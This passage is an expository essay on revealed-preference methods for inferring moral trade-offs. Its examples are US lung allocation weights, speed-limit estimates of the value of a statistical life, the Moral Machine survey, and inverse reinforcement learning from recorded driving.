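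The data therefore identify how triage level and waiting time affected the order in which patients were seen in these departments, under the targets and staffing they had, but not the moral weight of urgency relative to waiting. Even without targets or shortages, the order would depend on staff's beliefs about how quickly a patient would deteriorate, just as a doctor's beliefs about infection affect when she treats.

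### The weights implied by the old lung rules

Even when a computer ranks patients by fixed rules, the weights may not be apparent from those rules. Until 2023, the US Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) ranked candidates for donated lungs in 36 ordered classes. The classes depended on the candidate's age, whether their blood type was identical to the donor's or only compatible, and which of six distance zones their hospital was in. Within a class, the computer ranked candidates aged 12 or over by the lung allocation score, which ran from 0 to 100. The score combined expected survival over the next year without a transplant and expected survival in the first year after a transplant, with twice as much weight on survival without a transplant.

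Candidates in a farther zone always ranked below those in a nearer one. The first zone ended at 250 nautical miles, so a candidate with a score of 90 whose hospital was 251 nautical miles away ranked below a candidate with a score of 50 at 200 nautical miles.

To find out what weights these rules implied, Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, fitted a weighted sum to the computer's own rankings. For adult donors they used 6,466 lists from 2018, with an average of 402 candidates each. Their model, a rank-ordered logit, treats a list as a series of choices: the top candidate from everyone, the next from everyone else, and so on. The resulting score adds

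- 0.040 for each point of the lung allocation score,
- −0.007 for each nautical mile between the hospitals,
- 1.008 for an identical blood type, or −1.008 otherwise,
- −1.601 if the candidate is under 12.

A candidate's score rises by 1 for every 25 points of medical priority or every 143 miles closer. An identical blood type adds as much as being 288 miles closer. With these weights, the candidate at 251 miles scores 2.85 and the one at 200 miles scores 1.61, which reverses their ranking.

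The weighted sum reproduced most of the old order. For adult donors, the average Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.80, which means they agreed on about 90% of pairs of candidates. But the rules never applied a rate of 143 miles per 25 points. Distance had no effect within a zone and outweighed every other factor between zones, and the model averages the two. The computer applied the rules consistently, so the noise in the logit model represents only the mismatch between the rules and the formula, whereas in a survey it can represent a person's wavering. Stewart and colleagues also warn that the weights may not be the ones policymakers intended.

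### A survey beside the old rules

OPTN wanted to replace the classes with a points system, and it compared the weights implied by the old rules with a survey of values. Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*, reports the answers of 196 people, of whom 44% worked at transplant hospitals and 31% were patients or recipients' relatives. Respondents compared two goals at a time, such as treating the most urgent candidates and favouring those likely to survive longest, and rated from 1 to 9 how much more important one was than the other. A method called the analytic hierarchy process turned these ratings into percentage weights. Members of OPTN's lung committee did the same exercise.

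| | Implied by old rules | Committee | Community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7% | 27% | 18% |
| Survival after transplant | 3% | 10% | 19% |
| Age | 4% | 26% | 22% |
| Distance or ease of placement | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| Biological compatibility | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| Having donated an organ | – | 9% | 11% |

The community figures give equal weight to six groups of respondents, and the committee's published figures add up to only 91%.

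The 81% share for distance depends heavily on how far away candidates could be, so the gap over distance does not prove that the old rules badly misrepresented people's values. The analysts multiplied the weight per mile by the largest distance in the data, 4,415 miles, and compared the result with the largest possible effect of each other feature. If the largest distance had been 1,000 miles, the same weights would have given distance a share of 48%. At 500 miles, the share would have been 32%, slightly less than medical priority's 35%. The rate of 143 miles per 25 points is the same in every case. Alcorn acknowledges that 4,415 miles might be infeasible and that shorter ranges reduce distance's share considerably.

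Other rows are even less comparable. For adult donors, the old rules' 4% for age reflected priority for candidates aged 12 or over, whereas the survey's figures reflected priority for people under 18. The old rules' figure for compatibility covered only whether blood types were identical, while the survey asked about candidates who have trouble finding a suitable donor because of their blood type, antibodies or height.

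The survey results also depended on whose answers counted. The old allocation score divided its weight 67 to 33 between urgency and survival after a transplant. Transplant hospital staff preferred 56 to 44, and the general public preferred 36 to 64. Staff of the organizations that recover organs from donors ranked previous living donors first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last. Weighting the groups equally prevents hospital staff, who sent more replies, from dominating the result, but it is also a decision about whose values should count. Alcorn told the committee that the exercise was "not a public opinion survey" and that it should read the respondents' comments too.

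### From the survey to the points system

The committee reviewed the comparison in October 2020 and prepared to repeat the exercise, according to OPTN's summary of the meeting. An OPTN update from January 2021 lists the committee's final survey weights and the alternatives it sent for simulation, including one with 40% for ease of placement and another with 40% for biology. Valapour and colleagues report that the committee wanted further analysis before it decided how to balance the weights. In March 2023, lungs became the first organ allocated under the points system.

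| | Committee's final survey | Points before the 2025 change | Points after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | 29 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Survival after transplant | 13 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Biological compatibility | 17 | 15 | 14.2 |
| Under 18 | 31 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Having donated an organ | 4 | 5 | 4.7 |
| Ease of placement | 6 | 10 | 15 |

The survey informed the weights but did not determine them. Survival after a transplant, for instance, received nearly twice the weight implied by the committee's own answers. The new score also measures that survival over five years instead of one, which some respondents had complained was too short.

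Problems soon arose in the new system that a survey of values would not have revealed. In September 2023, OPTN changed the allocation to improve access for candidates with type O blood. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) reports that federal officials then documented a rise in the number of lungs allocated out of ranked order. The points describe who gets lungs only to the extent that people follow the ranking. To make the list easier to follow, OPTN's board voted on 20 November 2025 to raise the weight on ease of placement from 10% to 15% and reduce the other weights proportionally. The monitoring plan gives 7 May 2026 as the start date for the new rules.

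Besides the rise from 10% to 15%, the board changed how points fall with distance. Under the old formulas, a candidate 1,000 nautical miles away had about 1.5 fewer points than one 250 miles away. Under the new formula, the difference is 9.15 points. To make up for the extra 750 miles, the more distant candidate used to need extra waiting-list survival points equal to about 6% of the maximum, and now needs 39%. A reader can therefore learn little about a trade-off from a published percentage without also knowing the scale that converts each feature into points.

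The episode also bears on an objection from the American Society of Transplantation, which commented in 2021 on an OPTN ethics paper about points systems. The society said that the paper did not sufficiently consider justice for children and for racial and ethnic minorities, and that the process for changing the weights was unclear. OPTN's ethics committee replied to the comments in general that ethical principles could justify the system, and it made no substantive changes because the paper had wide support. The score does give children up to 20 points, but the committee did not say in its reply who may change the weights or how.

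In 2025 the board used its emergency powers to change the points before asking for public comment. Under its resolution, the comment period must begin within six months of the change taking effect, and the change expires after 12 months unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it. Publishing the points lets anyone calculate how much more weight distance now carries, which was difficult with the 36 classes, but it doesn't give patients a say before the change.

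## Weights inferred from driving and road safety

A state that raises a speed limit saves its drivers time and accepts some extra deaths, so the decision implies a weight between hours and lives. Economists usually convert the hours into money and report a value of a statistical life, which is the money a group accepts or pays for small changes in risk, divided by the expected number of deaths those changes add or prevent. If 100,000 people each accept $50 for an extra one-in-100,000 chance of dying, the value is $5 million, the total they accept for one expected death.

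The value of a statistical life is not the price of a certain death. Ashenfelter (2006) points out in *Measuring the Value of a Statistical Life* that people would give up all their wealth to avoid certain death, yet everyone takes small risks that more money or time could remove.

### Hours saved per additional death

In 1974 Congress imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour to save fuel. In 1987 it let states choose 65 on rural interstate highways, and 40 of the 47 states that had such highways did so. Ashenfelter and Greenstone used these decisions in *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, published in 2004.

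Drivers speed up where a road is safe and slow down in bad weather, so comparing fast roads with slow ones hides the deaths that speed causes. In a companion paper, *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life* (2004), an ordinary regression found almost no relation between speed and deaths. Ashenfelter and Greenstone therefore looked only at the changes that came with the new limit, comparing 21 states that adopted it with the seven that kept the old one, using data from 1982 to 1993. Speeds rose by about 4%, or 2.5 miles per hour, and fatality rates by about 35%.

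The companion paper turns such estimates into money as follows.

1. Before the change, traffic on the adopting states' rural interstates amounted to 6.122 billion hours of travel and 5,187 deaths, or about 1.18 million hours per death.
2. A 1% rise in deaths accompanied a fall in travel time of 0.113% in one version of the analysis and 0.099% in another.
3. Multiplying these percentages by 1.18 million gives about 133,000 and 117,000 hours saved per additional death.
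4. At the average wage of $12.33 an hour, in 1997 dollars, the time saved was worth $1.64 million or $1.44 million per death.

The main study's figures lie between these, at 125,000 hours and $1.54 million. In The Daily Princetonian's *professors calculate monetary statistical value of human life* (2002), Ashenfelter explained the hours figure as 45 million hours saved divided by 360 lives lost.

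### Why the figure is a ceiling

A state that accepted a higher speed limit that saved 125,000 hours per additional death might also have accepted one that saved only 50,000. Its decision shows only that it valued the hours saved more than the lives lost, so $1.54 million is an upper bound on its value of a statistical life. A state's refusal to raise its limit would give a lower bound, but nobody can observe how many hours a higher limit would have saved, or how many deaths it would have caused, in a state that never tried one.

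The bound applies to the average among states that raised their limits. Ashenfelter later wrote that it also covers the average across all states, but this doesn't follow. Suppose raising the limit would save time worth $1.5 million per additional death in each of two states. One values a life at $1 million and raises its limit, while the other values a life at $10 million and refuses. We observe only the $1.5 million figure, but the average value across both states is $5.5 million.

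With further assumptions, a researcher can try to estimate the value itself. To do this, Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2002), in an early version of the study, used differences between states in how likely they were to adopt the new limit. Their estimates were generally below $1.54 million but very imprecise.

Other public choices imply a minimum value for a life. In 1972 the US government agreed to pay for kidney dialysis, which costs roughly $50,000 for each year of life it provides. Ashenfelter's rule of thumb counts saving a 40-year-old as saving 40 years, which would make a life worth at least $2 million. This minimum is higher than the maximum inferred from the speed limit, which would look like a contradiction if one person had made both decisions, but different bodies made them, at different times and prices. Dialysis also saves identifiable patients, whose lives voters may value more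 than an unknown driver's.

### Whose trade-off it is

Ashenfelter and Greenstone attribute the weight to a driver and voter near the middle of public opinion. This is right only if legislators knew roughly how many deaths to expect and followed the wishes of such voters. Both assumptions are plausible. A widely circulated 1984 National Research Council report had described the effects of speed limits, and none of the states that adopted higher limits later reversed its decision. Higher limits also save time for largely the same people whose risk they raise, whereas many safety rules make one group pay to protect another.

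This estimate also depends on what the legislators believed, as it did for the doctor who overestimated infections. If they expected only half the deaths that followed, they thought they were saving 250,000 hours per death, and the upper limit on their value of a statistical life would be about $3.1 million.

Converting the hours into money adds a second trade-off, between time and money, that the decision doesn't reveal. If a driver values an hour on the road at half her wage instead of her full wage, the ceiling falls from $1.54 million to $0.77 million. The hours are also vehicle-hours, because the companion paper divides miles travelled by average speed. With an average of 1.5 people in each vehicle, 125,000 vehicle-hours are 187,500 hours of people's time.

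The largest uncertainty comes from the form of the equation, and the states' decisions don't show which form is right. Using rural interstates alone, Ashenfelter reports $1.64 million when the equation relates percentage changes in time and deaths, and $5.92 million when it relates the quantities themselves.

Estimates for single states vary even more, from −$1.12 million in Arkansas to $9.71 million in Wisconsin. Sampling error alone could produce this spread, so the estimates don't show that people in Wisconsin value life more. Only three of the 21 estimates were statistically significant. Ashenfelter and Greenstone calculated that if journals published only those three, the published average would be $2.31 million, about twice the average for all 21 states.

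### The values regulators use now

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), on a page effective 20 March 2026, sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The value for 2012 was $9.1 million. The increase reflects changes in prices and real incomes, because the department has kept the method it adopted in 2013, which relies on studies of how much more people earn in dangerous jobs.

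Wage studies have the same weakness as comparisons between fast and slow roads, because dangerous and safe jobs also differ in required skill and working conditions. Ashenfelter cites research in which riskier jobs paid less in more than half the equations.

The official figure implies a much higher weight on life than the 1987 decisions did. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* sets the value of travel time as a percentage of hourly income. Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, lists the federal value for personal travel between cities as $28.20 an hour. At that rate, a higher speed limit would have to save about 500,000 hours per additional death to be worthwhile, four times what the states accepted. If each vehicle carries 1.5 people, the requirement is still 2.7 times as high.

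The gap doesn't prove that regulators value life more than voters do. The larger estimate of $5.92 million equals about 480,000 hours at the 1986 wage, which nearly eliminates the difference. Legislators may also have expected fewer deaths, and Americans have become richer since 1987.

A 2026 rule changed how much agencies must rely on such figures. The National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* (2026) describes the rule, which the Department of Transportation issued on 27 April. A new regulation must now come with either a cost-benefit analysis or a reasoned explanation of why its expected impact or the safety need makes one unnecessary. The department may still adopt a regulation whose costs exceed its benefits if it explains why.

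Other agencies made larger changes. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency said it would stop putting a dollar value on avoided harm to health while it considered other techniques, as Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) reports. The next month the Consumer Product Safety Commission dropped a 2024 policy of valuing a child's life at twice an adult's. Lisa Robinson, whose research the commission had cited, had criticized the old policy, according to Legal Newsline's *Federal agency strikes Biden-era value of children's lives*. She agreed that the value is probably larger for children, but thought it unrealistic for the value to halve on a person's 18th birthday.

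### Crash dilemmas and the Moral Machine

The speed limit study treats all deaths alike, but in surveys about imaginary crashes, respondents are asked whether age and other personal features should count. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) used a website about self-driving cars to collect 39.61 million decisions from more than 2.3 million participants in 233 countries and territories.

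Each session showed 13 unavoidable crashes, each with two possible outcomes. In one scenario, a car's brakes fail, and it can either stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

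The main measure is the average marginal component effect. This is the average difference in the probability that people prefer an option when one attribute changes, taken over all combinations of the other attributes. The definition comes from *The perceived deservingness of COVID-19 healthcare in the Netherlands*, a survey about priority for intensive care that uses the same measure. In the Moral Machine, the probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than the probability of sparing old ones. If every relevant crash set young against old, participants spared the young about 75% of the time. Only the preferences for sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer were comparably strong.

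An effect of 0.49 does not measure the exchange rate between young and old lives. Suppose everyone in one town would save a child over one pensioner but not over two, and everyone in another town would save a child over ten pensioners. In crashes involving one child and one pensioner, both towns would always save the child, so both would have an effect of 1. To measure the exchange rate, a researcher has to vary the number of pensioners and find the number at which people switch to saving them.

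The effect also depends on which crashes the researcher includes, even when people's values stay the same. Suppose people always save the larger group and consider age only when the groups are equal in size. If age and group size vary independently, the effect of age is 0.5 when half the crashes in a survey have equal groups and 0.1 when a tenth do.

The same caution applies to single characters. The probability of sparing a girl was 0.15 higher than that of sparing an adult, but this doesn't mean that a girl's life is worth 1.15 adult lives.

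Preferences also differed between countries, which a worldwide average obscures. Awad and colleagues compared 130 countries, with samples ranging from 101 to 448,125 respondents. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a cluster of largely Asian and Islamic countries, and stronger in a cluster of mainly Latin American countries and others with French influence. Respondents' age, sex, income, education, politics and religion made little difference. Because participants chose to visit the website, even the largest national sample may not represent its country.

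### From crash answers to utility weights

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018), Ritesh Noothigattu and co-authors used answers from 1.3 million Moral Machine participants. They modeled how each participant valued an outcome as a weighted sum of its features plus normally distributed noise, which is similar to a logit model. They then averaged the participants' weights and chose the outcome that scored highest with those average weights. Under their model, a large class of voting rules would choose the same outcome.

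Averaging coefficients across participants gives more influence to people who answer consistently, because each participant's coefficients are her weights multiplied by her precision. Suppose one person counts a child as three adults, and her coefficients are 3 for a child and 1 for an adult. Another counts a child and an adult equally but answers less consistently, so both her coefficients are 0.2. The averages are 1.6 for a child and 0.6 for an adult, which makes a child worth about 2.7 adults, close to the first person's view only because she answers more consistently.

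In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018), Richard Kim and co-authors replaced the list of characters with more abstract features, so that a girl counts as human, young and female. They also used a hierarchical model, so they needed fewer answers from each person.

If being human has a weight of 1 and being young adds 0.5, this kind of model implies that two children are worth three adults. This exchange rate assumes that weights add up in the same way for any number of people. Someone who would save one child over one adult, but would otherwise always save the larger group, has no constant rate. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* describes a similar aim, turning crash scenarios into comparative costs, as the first step towards a model that can make such decisions.

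Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray argued in 2020 that the apparent wish for unequal treatment came from the format of the Moral Machine survey. When they let participants say that a car should treat two kinds of people equally, most wanted it to ignore age, sex and social status. The Moral Machine team defended its work in a published reply.

Both results can be right because they concern different choices. Someone who must choose which of two people dies may favour the child, yet not want manufacturers to build cars that identify and favour children. Equal treatment is also a property of a policy, and Flanigan and Si showed that choices between single cases can fail to reveal such properties. But if people gave age no weight, their forced choices should have split evenly, and they didn't. Many people probably favour the young and also think a car shouldn't act on that preference.

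"Treat them equally" leaves open what the car should do. It could stay on course, choose at random or save the larger group, so a researcher who wants to infer how much weight respondents give to the number of lives saved would have to ask which they mean. Germany's 2017 guidelines for automated driving prohibit distinctions based on personal features such as age, but they also leave open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many.

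### Learning a reward from recorded driving

Most driving involves small changes in risk, not a choice of victims. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a sequence of actions to infer the reward function behind them. The reward function acts as a utility function, but it scores each moment of a drive, and the driver tries to maximize the total.

The features might be speed, headway (the time gap to the car in front) and lateral distance from cyclists. Suppose a researcher records a driver passing cyclists 100 times, each time in one of three ways.

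| Manoeuvre | Distance from cyclist | Time lost | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives straight past | 1 m | 0 s | 11 |
| Slows and moves over | 2 m | 2 s | 85 |
| Waits for an empty road | 2.5 m | 7 s | 4 |

Brian Ziebart and co-authors introduced maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning in 2008 and tested it on taxi routes. The method finds weights for these features in five steps.

1. Write the reward of each manoeuvre as a weighted sum, a × distance − b × time lost.
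2. Start with a guess, such as a = b = 0.
3. Give each manoeuvre a probability proportional to e^reward. With both weights at zero, each has a probability of one third.
4. Compare the averages this predicts with the recorded ones. The guess predicts 1.83 metres and 3 seconds, but the driver averaged 1.91 metres and 1.98 seconds. She left more room and lost less time, so raise both a and b.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the averages match.

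The result is a ≈ 4.1 and b ≈ 1.0, so the driver gives up about four seconds for another metre of room.

If the driver had more manoeuvres to choose from, many probability distributions would match the two averages. The method selects the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread, to avoid adding any pattern the averages don't require. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes an equivalent interpretation, in which the driver maximizes her total reward plus a bonus for varying her behaviour.

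Real manoeuvres also affect what happens next. A driver who closes up to the car in front may have to brake a moment later. The method therefore gives each action a in situation s a long-run value,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × the expected V(s′), with V(s) = ln Σ e^Q(s, a).

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, and γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the future counts. The sum is over all actions available in s. The driver chooses each action with probability e^(Q(s, a) − V(s)), which is the logit formula with long-run values in place of weighted sums.

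Economists have used the same formula since the 1980s and call it dynamic discrete choice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains the connection and gives the example of an engineer who wants software to learn from expert drivers in traffic. Engineers treat the randomness as mere variety in the driving, while economists attribute it to a private influence that the driver knew about and the researcher didn't. On the economists' reading, some of the 11 close passes may have been sensible responses to a lorry coming up behind.

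The lecture note also presents a recent estimation method that covers both traditions and uses a fixed log of past behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the subject from preferences to beliefs, which matter here because drivers act on the risks they perceive.

### Rewards that produce the same driving

A driver's behaviour fits many reward functions. If a researcher assumes only that the driver acts optimally, a reward of zero for every manoeuvre fits perfectly, because all ways of driving are then equally good. The maximum-entropy method rules this out, because it predicts that a driver with zero reward would choose every manoeuvre equally often. But it can't rule out a reward equal to the logarithm of how often the driver chose each manoeuvre. This reward describes a driver who wants to do exactly what she does, which is one of the absurd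 explanations Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Requiring the reward to depend on a few features, such as distance and time, removes most rewards of this kind.

The scale of the reward is also ambiguous, as it is in the logit model, but the rate of four seconds per metre is the same at any scale.

A less obvious ambiguity comes from shaping terms, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed in 1999. Choose any number Φ(s) for each situation, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

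r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The driver gains a situation's Φ when she enters it and loses the same amount when she leaves. This changes the total for every drive between the same start and finish by the same amount, so her choices don't change.

Shaping can move a penalty from a danger to the act that leads to it. Suppose that on a dry road, braking late leaves a driver within a second of the car in front 20% of the time, and braking early never does. She might dislike being that close, with a penalty of 10 each time, or she might not mind it but dislike braking late, with a penalty of 2. The expected penalty for braking late is 2 in both cases, so her driving on dry roads can't show whether she gives weight to the dangerous situation or only to the habit of braking late.

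A second environment can distinguish the two rewards. Suppose that on a wet road, braking late leaves her too close 80% of the time and saves time worth 3. The two rewards then predict the following.

| Reward | Brakes late on dry roads | Brakes late on wet roads |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes being too close | 73% | 0.7% |
| Dislikes braking late | 73% | 73% |

Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Łukasz Szpruch proved in 2021 that, in the maximum-entropy model, behaviour determines the reward up to a constant if it is observed in sufficiently different environments, or if it comes from people who share a reward but give the future different weights. Observing a car driver and a lorry driver on the same road could also determine the reward, because a lorry takes longer to stop.

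These results assume that the reward stays the same and that drivers know how their surroundings have changed. If the lorry driver cares more about safety, a researcher who assumes a shared reward will misread the difference. A driver who doesn't realize the road is slippery will look as if she doesn't mind being close to other cars.

Some questions can be answered without identifying a unique reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* points out that data can identify a quantity if it is the same for every reward that fits the observed choices. For example, shaping adds the same amount to the value of any two driving styles from the same starting point, so the difference in value doesn't change. A researcher can therefore compare how well two styles serve a driver's goals on the roads she already uses, even if the separate rewards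 remain ambiguous. Predicting how she would drive on new roads usually requires knowing more about the reward.

### Why recorded driving can't put a weight on a death

Crashes are so rare that recordings of driving contain almost none. The speed limit data imply one death per 1.18 million hours of driving on rural interstates, so a researcher who recorded 10,000 hours would have less than a 1% chance of observing a death.

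If the model's list of possible manoeuvres includes no crashes, harm never varies, and any weight on harm fits the data. Adding a crash to the list doesn't help much. The recorded drives contain no crashes, but the model always gives crashes some probability, so step 4 of the method raises the crash penalty without limit. A model that predicts one crash in 10,000 passes gives 100 crash-free passes a 99% chance, and a model that predicts one in a million gives them a 99.99% chance. The recordings hardly distinguish these models, so the final weight depends mostly on when the software stops or how strongly it discourages large weights.

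The researcher could instead infer the weight on harm from the room that drivers leave. The driver above gives up four seconds to leave another metre, but the recordings don't show how much she thinks that metre reduces the risk, or how much of her caution comes from fear of killing the cyclist rather than from courtesy, habit or the law. The implied weight on a cyclist's death depends on both.

| Risk of death she thinks a metre removes | Share of her caution due to that risk | Hours she would give up per death avoided |
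|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | All | 1,100 |
| 1 in a million | A quarter | 280 |
| 1 in 100 million | All | 111,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | A quarter | 28,000 |

The driver behaves identically in all four rows, though the highest weight is 400 times the lowest. More hours of recordings would make the four-second estimate more precise but would not narrow this range. Recordings from different roads could narrow it if the risk varied between roads while courtesy and habit stayed the same, but the researcher would still need to know what the driver believed about each road.

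Software that copies a driver's behavior can work well without identifying which of the four weights is hers, because all four imply the same distance from a cyclist in ordinary traffic. They differ in how much delay they imply a car should accept to avoid a likely fatal collision, but the recordings don't contain that situation. To choose among the weights, the researcher needs crash records to estimate the risk, and a survey or experiment to find out what drivers believe about it.
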